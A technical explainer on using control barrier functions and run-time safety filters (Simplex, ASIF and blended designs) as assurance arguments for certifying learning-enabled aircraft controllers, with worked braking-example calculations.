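# Using control-theoretic invariance guarantees as assurance arguments when certifying learning-enabled systems

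## Why learning controllers are hard to certify

In certification, an authority decides whether a vehicle or other system meets the standards for its class. For aircraft, the central question is airworthiness, or fitness to fly safely. Certification practice developed around control systems that engineers design by hand, and it is poorly suited to controllers that learn their behaviour from data. One proposed remedy from control theory is to place a small, verifiable component between the learned controller and the vehicle, and prove that the vehicle then stays within a set of safe states whatever the learned controller commands. Control theorists call this property forward invariance. The proof, together with evidence that its assumptions hold on the real vehicle, is used in place of directly verifying the learned controller. A certifying authority has to decide whether that substitution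 is good enough, and most of the work on this question concerns aircraft.

### What an applicant has to show

The main reference for US military aircraft is MIL-HDBK-516C, the Department of Defense handbook *Airworthiness Certification Criteria*. It covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft, both fixed-wing and rotary-wing. The handbook is organized into certification criteria, which are requirements that the authority expects an applicant to show are met. One criterion, for example, requires evaluating the aircraft's software as a possible contributor to hazardous events. Each criterion has a method of compliance, which is the agreed way to show that the aircraft meets it, such as an analysis, a simulation or a flight test. The results are the evidence that the aircraft meets the criterion.

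The handbook is guidance only, and nobody can cite it as a requirement in its own right. The airworthiness authority uses it to draw up a list of criteria for each aircraft, dropping those that do not apply and adding new ones where the handbook has no suitable entry. The resulting document records the criteria, requirements and methods of compliance for that aircraft, according to slides from the US National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA). This flexibility matters for learned controllers because they may need a method of compliance that the handbook's writers did not foresee.

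*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) points out that the handbook's criteria implicitly treat the control function as a set of simple linear functions that an engineer can check directly against the vehicle. Its example is the proportional-integral-derivative controller, which computes its command from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. An engineer can combine the equations of such a controller with those of the aircraft and work out how the two will respond together. The case for safety then consists of verified properties of the controller and verified properties of the vehicle, from which the reviewer infers that the aircraft is airworthy. The reasoning behind that inference is informal or unrecorded.

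Civil practice is much the same. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, describes conventional techniques as assuming that a designer can explain every aspect of the design. Designers start with requirements for the whole aircraft, derive requirements for each system and then for each item of hardware or software, and show at every step that the lower requirements account for the higher ones. In principle, a reviewer can trace any software function back up to the reason it exists.

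### Frozen and online-learning controllers

In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Learning-Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, Musau (2022) calls anything engineers build by machine learning or another data-driven method a learning-enabled component. A learning-enabled controller is usually a neural network. It takes numbers describing the vehicle's state, passes them through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and outputs a command. Training adjusts the weights until the commands score well on some measure of performance. Engineers are drawn to these controllers for their performance. Rowanhill and colleagues cite networks that outdid humans in military flight scenarios after reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

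Training breaks the chain that links each part of a design to a requirement. The FAA gives the example of a large network whose thousands of weights perform basic arithmetic. No weight corresponds to a requirement on the aircraft, and the designer cannot derive requirements that describe the network, because the trained network is itself the lowest-level requirement. Failure analysis is also harder, because engineers usually list the ways an item can go wrong and trace each one to its effects, but they may have no way to identify the anomalous behaviours of a learned item.

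How hard a learning controller is to certify depends on whether it keeps learning in operation. A frozen controller, which the FAA calls "learned AI", has parameters that don't change after deployment. An online-learning controller, which the FAA calls "learning AI", keeps changing its parameters in operation. The maker of a frozen controller can still improve it by recording flight data, retraining the network on the ground and issuing a new version, but each version goes through safety assurance before it flies, so engineers have examined the version in use. An online-learning controller no longer matches the version they examined after its first update. The FAA concludes that nobody can qualify every version of such a system and that assurance has to address the learning process itself, which it regards as a matter for research.

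### Why testing cannot close the gap

When nobody can explain a controller, flying or simulating it for long enough to trust it is hard because aviation demands such high reliability. In commercial aviation, the gravest failures must be "extremely improbable", which Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give as a probability of 10^-9, or one in a billion flight hours. This requirement is less extreme than it looks, because an aircraft carries many critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, estimate that just one such system failing at that rate has about a one in ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

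The amount of testing follows from a short calculation. Suppose failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in t hours is then e^(-λt). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a system failing at rate λ would have had at most a 5% chance of surviving it:

e^(-λt) ≤ 0.05, so t ≥ -ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

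For λ = 10^-9 per hour, this gives about 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) states the same rule, with a factor of 4.6 instead of 3 for 99% confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out (per hour) | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | Failure-free hours, 99% confidence | Time for 100 aircraft flying without pause, 95% confidence |
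|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 3 × 10^5 | 4.6 × 10^5 | about 4 months |
| 10^-7 | 3 × 10^7 | 4.6 × 10^7 | about 34 years |
| 10^-9 | 3 × 10^9 | 4.6 × 10^9 | about 3,400 years |

Ladkin and Littlewood name two 1993 papers as the canonical treatments of the problem, one by Littlewood and Strigini and the other by Butler and Finelli. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli took a target failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission, or about 10^-10 per hour. A system that just meets this target has a mean time to failure of about 10^10 hours, so testing until the first failure would take on average 1.14 million years with one unit and 114 years with 10,000 units.

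Discussions of this problem often cite a figure from road traffic, which Rowanhill and colleagues give in the wrong unit. They write that traditional verification would take hundreds of billions of hours of testing, but the study they cite, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, gives hundreds of billions of miles, and only as the upper end of its range. At 25 miles per hour, 100 billion miles takes 4 billion hours, so the error overstates the testing time by a factor of 25. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars have a fatality rate no higher than that of human drivers (1.09 deaths per 100 million miles), the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at the same speed. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Testing is therefore still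 impractical as the only evidence that a vehicle is safe.

One possible way to reduce the testing needed is to use prior knowledge of the system, an approach Littlewood and Strigini analysed in Bayesian terms. An observer with no prior knowledge who has seen t0 failure-free hours should assign probability t0/(t0 + t) to a further t hours without failure, so even 10^9 failure-free hours give only a 50% chance of another 10^9. Prior knowledge helps, but to reach the target after a feasible test, the observer must be nearly convinced before the test begins. For a network that nobody can explain, it is hard to see where that confidence would come from.

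Finding and fixing errors during testing doesn't help enough either. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the error rates of six programs as testers removed one bug after another. For one program, testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the trend reached the target, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to find. Redundancy works well for hardware but is equally disappointing for software. If three versions of a program vote and each fails independently, together they can be far more reliable than any one of them. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than independence would predict. There is no obvious reason to expect several networks trained on overlapping data to do better.

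Simulation is the most serious of these proposals, since computers can now easily simulate enormous numbers of flights. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisited their earlier paper after two decades. They argue that the doubt is then about whether the test harness and the oracle, the mechanism that judges whether each result was correct, can be trusted. For a flight controller, the fidelity of the simulated aircraft and weather would also be in doubt.

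All of these figures also assume that future operation resembles the test. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs must be identical. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode, in which a particular combination of inputs stops the software from doing its critical job. An operating history without that combination looks flawless, but it is no guide for a new user whose inputs occasionally include it. The system must stay the same too. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a post to a system safety mailing list, quotes Strigini stating this assumption explicitly for Kalra and Paddock's inference. A frozen controller can satisfy it, but an online-learning controller violates it by design, so hours flown before an update provide little evidence about the updated controller.

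Conventional flight software cannot pass a 3-billion-hour test either, and Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that the civil 10^-9 figure explicitly excluded software faults. Authorities have instead relied on how software is developed, through guidance such as DO-178B and its successor DO-178C, with more scrutiny for more critical functions. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini still objected that authorities demand a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can demonstrate it, accept some other, insufficient method. Defenders of the practice argued that certification is right not to require the demonstration because it is infeasible. The dispute hardly matters for learned controllers, because the process-based substitute depends on traceable requirements and an explicable design, which a trained network lacks.

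### Verifying the network, or verifying a filter

Direct verification tries to prove that no permitted input to the trained network leads to a forbidden result. Some tools use satisfiability modulo theories, in which the network and the property are written as logical and arithmetic constraints and a solver searches for a counterexample. If the solver shows that none exists, the property holds for every permitted input, including those no tester would have thought to try. Large networks are hard to verify this way because the number of cases can grow exponentially. In a common type of network, each unit is either on or off for a given input, so n units can produce 2^n cases. Controllers are harder still because their commands change the vehicle's state, which becomes their next input, and the proof has to cover this loop over time.

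Rowanhill and colleagues judged in 2023 that direct verification had made some progress but remained immature. They report that the effort grows only linearly on many benchmarks but is still exponential in the worst case, and they expect that direct analysis may one day be feasible for many problems. They do not say at what size of network or vehicle model the methods stop working. In 2021, Hobbs and colleagues wrote that the complexity and changing nature of learned controllers often rule out rigorous guarantees. Judgements of that age are a poor guide to what the tools can handle in 2025 or 2026, so an applicant with a small frozen controller should check whether direct verification is feasible before ruling it out. Better engineering does not remove the exponential worst case, however. A proof about a network also covers only one set of weights, so it no longer applies once an online-learning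 controller updates itself, unless someone has also proved something about the updates.

The alternative is to verify something simpler around the network instead of the network itself. In a run-time assurance architecture, the network is the primary controller, which pursues the task but is not trusted to be safe, and a safety filter replaces or changes any command that would endanger the vehicle. The filter's design does not depend on how the primary controller works. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that safety verification therefore gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when that controller changes. They also caution that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller, even with a filter. The case for safety now has three parts instead of two: a reduced set of properties of the controller, the properties of the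 filter, and a reduced set of properties of the vehicle.

Each part may be easier to verify, but getting from the parts to the conclusion takes more steps, and the handbook's criteria were not written for that reasoning. Rowanhill and colleagues warn that, without an explanation, reviewers would have to accept a large amount of detailed evidence that bears only indirectly on the vehicle's safety. They propose an assurance argument, a structured chain of claims, reasoning and evidence meant to justify a conclusion about a system. To show that a drone will not leave its assigned area, for example, the argument might claim that every command passes through the filter, that the filter allows only commands that keep the drone inside, and that the drone responds to commands as the filter's designers assumed. An inspection of the wiring and software could support the first claim, a mathematical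 proof the second, and flight tests the third. Regulators and operators already use such arguments for British nuclear plants and military aircraft, and for medical devices in the United States. Most of the reasoning in these arguments is inductive, so the evidence makes the conclusion credible but does not guarantee it, even when one of the steps is a proof.

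## What an invariance proof guarantees

The proof in such an argument is about a mathematical model of the vehicle, and it shows that no motion of the model leaves a chosen set of states. The state, written x, is the list of numbers that determines how the vehicle will move next, such as its position, speed and attitude. The command, written u, must lie in the set U of commands that the actuators can carry out. The usual model gives the rate of change of the state as

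x' = f(x) + g(x)u

Here f(x) is the drift, or how the state changes when the command is zero, and g(x) is the effect of each unit of command. Both can be complicated functions of the state, but the conditions below are still linear in u.

A vehicle driving straight towards a fixed obstacle is simple enough to work through by hand. Its state is the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v ≥ 0. The command u is the acceleration, which is negative when the vehicle brakes, and the maximum braking deceleration is a. The model is d' = -v and v' = u.

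### Safe states and invariant sets

The safety requirement is that the vehicle never hits the obstacle, so d must never fall below zero. Meeting the requirement now is not enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit anything but certainly will. A stop under full braking takes a distance of v²/(2a), so the states from which the vehicle can still stop are those with h ≥ 0, where

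h = d - v²/(2a)

The quantity h is the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop.

A set of states is forward invariant if every motion that starts in the set stays in it. This is a property of the vehicle and its controller together. The set h ≥ 0 is forward invariant if the controller always brakes fully until the vehicle stops, but not if it always accelerates. A set is control invariant if some permitted control law makes it forward invariant. The set d ≥ 0 is not control invariant, because with a = 5 m/s² no permitted law can stop a vehicle in time if it is 10 m from the obstacle and moving towards it at 20 m/s. The set h ≥ 0 is control invariant, and for this model it is the largest control invariant set that avoids collisions.

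### Nagumo's boundary condition

In 1942 the mathematician Mitio Nagumo published conditions for invariance that do not require solving the equation of motion. Menner and Lavretsky (2024), in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*, give an English version of his German paper. The idea is that a continuous motion can leave a set only through its boundary, so it is enough to check the direction of motion there. If the set consists of the states with h(x) ≥ 0, the condition is

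h' ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0

The set h ≥ 0 is forward invariant exactly when h' ≥ 0 everywhere on its boundary, provided that h and the equation of motion are well behaved. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) requires that the gradient of h is not zero anywhere on the boundary. Without this requirement, a set can pass the check even though the system leaves it. For example, a number x that increases at the constant rate x' = 1 leaves the set x ≤ 0. If h = -x³ describes this set, then h' = -3x², which is zero at the boundary, so the condition holds. If h = -x, then h' = -1 and the condition correctly fails. Ames and colleagues note that the paper that first proved their main theorem relied on this requirement without stating it, so a reviewer of such a proof should check for it.

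The equation must also have only one solution from each starting state. Suppose x' = 2√|x| and the set is again x ≤ 0. At x = 0 the speed is zero, so the boundary condition holds. One solution from there stays at zero forever, but x = t² is also a solution, and it leaves the set at once. Engineers usually rule this out by requiring the functions in the model to be Lipschitz, which means that a change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The square root fails this requirement because its slope at zero is infinite. Nagumo's weaker result guarantees only that at least one solution stays in the set. He needed a Lipschitz-type condition to prove that every solution does, which is the result a safety argument needs.

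### The barrier condition

By the chain rule, the rate of change of h along the motion is

h' = L_f h + L_g h u

where L_f h is the gradient of h multiplied by f, and L_g h is the gradient multiplied by g. These are the rate at which h changes through drift and the rate that each unit of command adds.

Nagumo's condition is awkward for a controller to use directly, because it applies only on the boundary, and a controller that waited until then would have to intervene abruptly. Requiring h' ≥ 0 everywhere would work but is far too strict. In the braking example, it would force the vehicle to brake fully whenever it was moving, however far away the obstacle was. Control barrier functions relax the requirement inside the set:

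L_f h + L_g h u ≥ -αh

where α is a positive constant. The function h is a control barrier function if every state in the set has at least one permitted command that satisfies this inequality.

The proof that the vehicle then stays in the set is short. The inequality says that h' + αh ≥ 0. Multiplying by e^(αt), which is always positive, turns the left side into the derivative of e^(αt)h(t). That product therefore never decreases, so it is always at least h(0), its value at the start. Dividing by e^(αt) gives

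h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(-αt) ≥ 0

The vehicle can reduce its margin, but no faster than a rate proportional to what remains. With a margin of 10 m and α = 1 per second, at least 3.7 m is left after one second and 0.5 m after three. A vehicle that starts strictly inside the set never reaches the boundary in finite time. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2015) uses Nagumo's theorem for a vehicle that starts exactly on the boundary, where h = 0 and the barrier condition becomes h' ≥ 0. Comparing h with a simpler one-dimensional equation, as this proof does, can also relax some of the assumptions about unique solutions, according to *Characterizing Safety* (2019).

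In the general theory, any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 can replace αh. Ames and colleagues report a converse for this general form. If a set is closed and bounded, the gradient condition holds, and some control law can keep the vehicle inside, then h satisfies the barrier condition for some such function. Using the barrier condition therefore does not rule out any set of this kind that could be made safe by other means.

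### The braking example in numbers

For the approaching vehicle, h' = -v - (v/a)u. The barrier condition is therefore -v - (v/a)u ≥ -αh, and for a moving vehicle this rearranges to

u ≤ a(αh/v - 1)

If a = 5 m/s², v = 20 m/s, d = 50 m and α = 1 per second, the stopping distance is 40 m, so h is 10 m, and u must not exceed 5 × (10/20 - 1) = -2.5 m/s². The vehicle must use at least half of its braking power, even though it could wait a little and still stop in time.

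The bound never requires more than full braking inside the set, because h is at least zero there, so αh/v is at least zero and the bound is at least -a. It equals -a only on the boundary, where full braking is the only safe choice. When the vehicle is stationary, u drops out and the condition becomes 0 ≥ -αh, which holds throughout the set. Every state in the set therefore has a permitted command, so h is a control barrier function.

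The choice of α affects how early the restriction starts, but not which states are safe. The table gives the largest acceleration that the condition permits at 20 m/s.

| Distance to obstacle | h | α = 0.5 per second | α = 1 per second | α = 2 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 0 m | -5 m/s² | -5 m/s² | -5 m/s² |
| 50 m | 10 m | -3.75 m/s² | -2.5 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | -2.5 m/s² | 0 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
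| 80 m | 40 m | 0 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 15 m/s² |

A larger α makes the system brake later and harder. In principle this is just as safe, but braking later leaves less margin for anything not included in the model.

Ames and colleagues point out that the barrier condition makes the safe set attractive, so that if noise or a modelling error pushes the vehicle out, the same condition drives it back. This property, often claimed for barrier functions, holds only if permitted commands can also satisfy the condition outside the set. In the example, at 20 m/s and 35 m from the obstacle, h is -5 m and the condition requires braking of at least 6.25 m/s², which the brakes cannot deliver. Full braking only keeps h at -5 m, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. An applicant who relies on recovery from outside the set has to show that the actuators can deliver the commands it requires.

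Although the requirement is about distance, setting h = d would not constrain the command u. In that case h' = -v, which does not contain u, so no command can change h' immediately. Engineers either derive a function that includes speed, as here, or use extensions of the theory that handle constraints the command affects only through higher derivatives. *State Feedback Controllers with Operational Constraints* (2025) derives one such extension directly from Nagumo's theorem.

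### Allowing for disturbances

Real vehicles meet gusts and slopes, and no model is exact. The robust form of the theory adds an unknown disturbance w to the model:

x' = f(x) + g₁(x)u + g₂(x)w

Nobody knows w in advance, but the engineer states a set W that is supposed to contain it. In *Verification and Runtime Assurance for Dynamical Systems with Uncertainty*, Abate, Mote and colleagues (2021) define a robust control barrier function as one for which every state in the set has a command u that satisfies

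L_f h + L_g₁ h u + L_g₂ h w ≥ -αh for every w in W

The same command must work for every disturbance in W, because the controller issues it without information about which one will occur. The exponential argument then applies unchanged, and the vehicle stays in the set as long as the disturbance remains in W.

Suppose wind and slope can change the vehicle's acceleration by up to 1 m/s² in either direction. The old function h no longer works, because on its boundary the vehicle would have to brake at 6 m/s² to be sure of stopping, and it can brake at only 5 m/s². The guaranteed deceleration is now 4 m/s², so the right function is h = d - v²/8. At 20 m/s and 50 m, this gives h = 0 and permits only full braking, whereas the calculation without disturbances allowed -2.5 m/s². An engineer therefore has to shrink the safe set to make a filter robust, because asking for slightly more braking than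 before is not enough.

Robustness also requires more computation. If W is continuous, it contains infinitely many disturbances, so the condition becomes infinitely many inequalities. Each inequality is linear in w, so when W is a box, checking its corners is enough. But a box in p dimensions has 2^p corners, so ten independent disturbances require 1,024 checks. Abate and colleagues avoid this growth for safe sets with flat faces by bounding the disturbed motion with a disturbance-free system that has twice as many states. Their method needs only one inequality per face, however many disturbances there are.

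A barrier function designed without disturbances may still give some protection. Xu and colleagues show that, under a small bounded disturbance, the vehicle settles into a somewhat larger set, h ≥ -ε, where ε grows with the size of the disturbance. But they assume that the barrier condition also holds in a region around the safe set, and this assumption fails in the braking example. Engineers can also describe the unknown part of the model by a probability distribution, as is common when they learn the model from data. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), such methods typically show that the vehicle respects its limits with a stated probability. That is a weaker claim, and an authority would have to judge it against its target failure rate. With a bounded set, the guarantee covers only disturbances inside W, so evidence about the vehicle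 is needed to judge whether W is large enough.

### Why the primary controller drops out of the proof

The proof relies on the vehicle model, a starting state in the safe set, and the command reaching the actuators satisfying the barrier condition, but not on where that command came from. The primary controller may request full acceleration towards the obstacle, but h stays at or above zero as long as a filter passes on only commands that satisfy the condition. Abate and colleagues state the general result that, if h is a robust control barrier function, then for every Lipschitz requested control law and every continuous disturbance signal in W, their filter always finds a command and the set is robustly forward invariant.

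The invariance proof can stand in for verifying the network because it covers every request the network could make, including those of a badly trained or deliberately hostile controller. Testing samples only some of these requests. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) flew a filter based on barrier functions on a modified F-16 while pilots deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, load and position. The filter kept the aircraft within the limits in all fourteen test scenarios. Fourteen scenarios are far too few to establish a failure rate, but they show the guarantee working against hostile commands on a full-size aircraft.

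This version of the theorem still assumes that the primary controller's control law is Lipschitz. An ordinary neural network with finite weights usually meets this assumption, but a controller that jumps between a few fixed commands does not. The assumption ensures that the equation of motion has a unique solution. The exponential argument needs only that a solution exists and that the command actually applied satisfies the condition at almost every instant. A reviewer should check which version of the theorem an applicant is using, because the stronger assumption would make the guarantee depend on a property of the network again.

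The guarantee covers only what h describes. In the example, the vehicle will not hit the obstacle, but it may still be hit from behind by another vehicle. The proof also does not show that the vehicle will do its job. Ames and colleagues recall the distinction in computer science between safety, which means bad things never happen, and liveness, which means good things eventually do. A vehicle that stops 10 m short of the obstacle and stays there forever is safe in this sense. If stopping short is itself a hazard, as it would be for an aeroplane, the engineer has to define the safe set to exclude it.

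### Finding an invariant set

All of this requires a suitable function h. Singletary and colleagues call constructing control invariant sets perhaps the most fundamental challenge in the field. The difficulty comes mainly from actuator limits. If the vehicle could carry out commands of any size, any smooth h that the command directly affects throughout the region of interest would be a control barrier function. When brakes or control surfaces are limited, the engineer has to show that the limited command is always enough.

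For simple systems, an engineer can derive the set from physical insight, as in the braking example. Hobbs and colleagues also describe a freely rotating spacecraft. Without torque, its rotational energy is constant, so the states below any chosen energy form a control invariant set, however weak the thrusters are. A more general method is to find a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that a known controller always reduces. The states below a fixed level of this function are then invariant.

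Sets found this way are often smaller than they need to be. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a damped spring whose position and velocity must both stay between -1 and 1. Their Lyapunov function gives an ellipse covering about 69% of that square, although a larger invariant set exists. Software can search for suitable functions when the equations are polynomials, but the search takes a moderate to high amount of computation. When the obvious set is too large for the actuators, *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) proposes building a series of further sets and keeping only the states that lie in all of them. An explicit formula takes skill to find, but it needs little computation in flight and a reviewer can check it on paper, which is a considerable advantage for certification.

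Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest possible safe set instead of relying on insight. For each state, it finds the best commands the vehicle could use from then on and records the smallest safety margin along the resulting motion. If this value is not negative, the state is safe. The values satisfy a partial differential equation, which a computer typically solves on a grid of states that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points for each variable, the braking example needs 10,000 points, but a rigid aircraft with 12 state variables needs 10^24. Wabersich and Zeilinger wrote in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) that computing safe sets and safety controllers in advance is often limited to systems with three or four state dimensions. In 2026, Singletary and colleagues acknowledged progress on these equations but still considered the method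 impractical for high-dimensional systems.

The backup-set method avoids the grid by checking only the state the vehicle is in now. The engineer chooses a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop or returning to level flight, and a small set of states that is known to be invariant under it. A state counts as safe if the manoeuvre, started from that state, stays within the limits for a time T and ends in the small set. If h measures the margin to the limits and h_b is nonnegative exactly on the small set, the method computes

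h_I(x) = min{ h_b(state at time T), smallest value of h from time 0 to T }

with both terms evaluated along the simulated manoeuvre. The states with h_I ≥ 0 form an invariant set under the manoeuvre, because a vehicle that has flown part of it only has to finish the rest and then remain in the small set.

In the braking example, the manoeuvre is full braking and the small set contains the stationary states short of the obstacle. Starting at 20 m/s, 50 m from the obstacle, the vehicle stops after 4 seconds with 10 m to spare, so the state is safe. If T were only 3 seconds, the vehicle would still be moving at 5 m/s at the end of the simulation and the method would reject the same state. A longer T therefore gives a larger safe set, but it requires more computation in flight and gives model errors longer to build up. The set also depends on the manoeuvre. If the only backup is a climb, the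 method will reject a state from which the aircraft could escape only by turning.

A computer checks the manoeuvre at separate instants, so a strict proof needs an extra margin to cover the gaps between them. A filter that uses the barrier condition also needs the gradient of h_I, which requires calculating how the end of the manoeuvre depends on its start. For 12 state variables, this adds 144 differential equations to the simulation. Singletary and colleagues designed their F-16 filter to work without this gradient because the calculation scales poorly to aircraft models.

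A predictive safety filter replaces the fixed manoeuvre with a search. At each time step, it looks for a sequence of N commands that keeps the vehicle within its limits and ends in a known invariant set, which Wabersich and Zeilinger call the terminal safe set. It applies the first command and repeats the search at the next step. If a plan exists now, one also exists at the next step, because the filter can drop the command it just used and add one at the end that keeps the vehicle in the terminal set. The filter therefore gives the same kind of guarantee as a barrier function. It can accept states that a single backup manoeuvre would reject, because it can choose among many manoeuvres, but it has to solve an optimisation problem at every time step.

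The chain also breaks if a disturbance that the designers did not allow for pushes the vehicle into a state from which no plan exists, leaving the filter with no safe command to issue. Wabersich and Zeilinger let the plan break the limits at a penalty, and prove that their method brings the vehicle back to states where plans within the limits exist. They also suggest training a neural network to approximate the penalty where computing it in flight is too slow, although this puts a learned component inside the filter. Because the vehicle may exceed its limits on the way back, an applicant can present the method as a means of recovery but not as part of the invariance guarantee.

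## How a safety filter enforces the guarantee

The invariance proof assumes that every command reaching the actuators satisfies a safety condition. A safety filter enforces this condition in every control cycle. At the start of the cycle, the filter receives an estimate of the vehicle's state and the primary controller's requested command. If that command would keep the vehicle in the safe set, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it sends a safe one instead. The actuators carry out the command they receive until the next cycle, which comes a tenth of a second later in the simulations of Hobbs and colleagues. Their filter is designed to stay as close to the requested command as safety allows.

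Filters differ mainly in how they choose the replacement command, as the braking example shows. The vehicle is again 50 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, with maximum braking of 5 m/s², so an emergency stop would leave a margin h of 10 m. The primary controller now requests an acceleration of +1 m/s². With α = 1 per second, the barrier condition allows at most -2.5 m/s².

### Switching to a backup controller

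The Simplex architecture switches between two complete controllers. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, dates the name to 1998 and cites Lui Sha's 2001 description of the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". A monitor predicts the state the vehicle would reach by the end of the cycle under the requested command. If that state is in the safe set, a switch passes the command. Otherwise, the switch gives control to a simple backup controller that keeps the vehicle in the safe set from any state in it.

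The proof goes one cycle at a time. A vehicle that starts a cycle in the safe set either carries out a request that the monitor has found will keep it in the set at the end of the cycle, or follows the backup controller, which always keeps it in the set. In both cases, it starts the next cycle in the safe set.

In the braking example, accelerating at 1 m/s² for a tenth of a second would reduce h from 10 m to about 7.6 m, so the filter passes this request. It also passes the next three. After 0.4 seconds the vehicle is moving at 20.4 m/s and h is down to 0.3 m. Another cycle of acceleration would take h below zero, so the filter switches to full braking. If it keeps braking, the vehicle stops 0.3 m short of the obstacle.

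The filter also needs a rule for giving control back. An unlatched filter returns control as soon as a request passes the check again, which happens here when the vehicle has slowed to 2.4 m/s. The vehicle then accelerates for one cycle, the next request fails the check, and full braking resumes. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this rapid switching, known as chatter, can wear out actuators and make the ride unpleasant. A latched filter avoids chatter by keeping the backup controller active until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed period ending or a human operator deciding to switch back.

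When engineers have no formula for the safe set, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the state predicted for the end of the cycle. It passes the request only if the manoeuvre would succeed from there. If the check fails, the vehicle begins the manoeuvre from its present state, which passed the same check one cycle earlier. This works only if the vehicle arrived where the model predicted, so in practice engineers add a buffer. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the backup controller need not always find a safe plan in this version. The filter checks each plan before relying on it, and if a new plan fails, the vehicle can finish the last one that passed.

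### Solving for the nearest safe command

An active set invariance filter (ASIF) chooses from all the permitted commands instead of only two. In each cycle it solves the problem

minimise ‖u - u_req‖² over all u in U, subject to L_f h + L_g h u ≥ -αh

where u_req is the requested command. The quantity to minimise is the squared distance from the request. Because the barrier condition is linear in u, this is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that solvers handle quickly and reliably.

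For the approaching vehicle, the barrier condition becomes -4u - 10 ≥ 0, or u ≤ -2.5. The barrier filter therefore changes the request of +1 m/s² to -2.5 m/s², the nearest command that satisfies the condition. It would pass a request of -4 m/s² unchanged. If the primary controller keeps requesting +1 m/s², the braking increases gradually, to about 3.9 m/s² after one second and 4.5 m/s² after two. The Simplex filter goes from +1 to -5 m/s² in a single cycle.

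With only one barrier condition, the answer has a formula, so the aircraft does not have to carry a general-purpose solver. If the condition is a·u + b ≥ 0 and the actuator limits do not interfere, the output is

u = u_req + a max{0, -(a·u_req + b)}/‖a‖²

Here a is -4 and b is -10, so the request misses the condition by 14. The output is 1 - 4 × 14/16 = -2.5. A reviewer can check this arithmetic far more easily than an iterative solver.

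The ASIF, which engineers often call minimally invasive, makes the smallest change that the barrier condition allows at each instant, but that condition is stricter than safety requires. In the example, the ASIF overrides a request that the Simplex filter would have allowed for another 0.4 seconds. Hobbs and colleagues saw the same effect when they simulated both designs approaching a wall, and attribute the ASIF's slight extra caution to the α term. Which design interferes less depends on whether an engineer counts the interventions or measures their size.

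The guarantee also requires the quadratic program to have a solution in every safe state. A control barrier function ensures this when there is only one barrier condition. When there are several, Hobbs and colleagues state the requirement for each condition separately, which does not ensure that the conditions can be satisfied together. Suppose a second barrier condition limits braking to 1 m/s² so that a vehicle following closely does not hit the car from behind. Each condition can be satisfied by some permitted command, but no command brakes at 2.5 m/s² or more and also at 1 m/s² or less. An applicant therefore has to show that every safe state has a permitted command that satisfies all the conditions. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller in case the solver finds no solution, even though an ASIF with an explicit safe set does not otherwise need one.

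### Blending the request with the backup

The blended filter mixes the requested command and the backup command in proportions that depend on the safety margin. Singletary and colleagues, who flew this design on the modified F-16, write it as

k = (1 - λ)k_d + λk_b, with λ = exp(-β max{0, h})

where k_d is the requested command, k_b is the backup command and β is a positive constant. At the boundary of the safe set, h is zero, so λ is 1 and the backup controller has full control. Far inside the set, λ is close to zero and the request passes almost unchanged. On the aircraft, h is the margin h_I from the backup-set method. The filter uses only its value, not its gradient, and has no optimisation problem to solve.

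In the braking example, β = 0.1 per metre gives λ = e^(-1) ≈ 0.37, so the output is 0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × (-5), or about -1.2 m/s². The table compares the three designs at 20 m/s, with a request of +1 m/s² and a cycle of 0.1 s.

| Distance to obstacle | h | Simplex | ASIF, α = 1 per second | Blended filter, β = 0.1 per metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 0 m | -5 m/s² | -5 m/s² | -5 m/s² |
| 45 m | 5 m | +1 m/s² | -3.75 m/s² | -2.64 m/s² |
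| 50 m | 10 m | +1 m/s² | -2.5 m/s² | -1.21 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | +1 m/s² | 0 m/s² | +0.19 m/s² |
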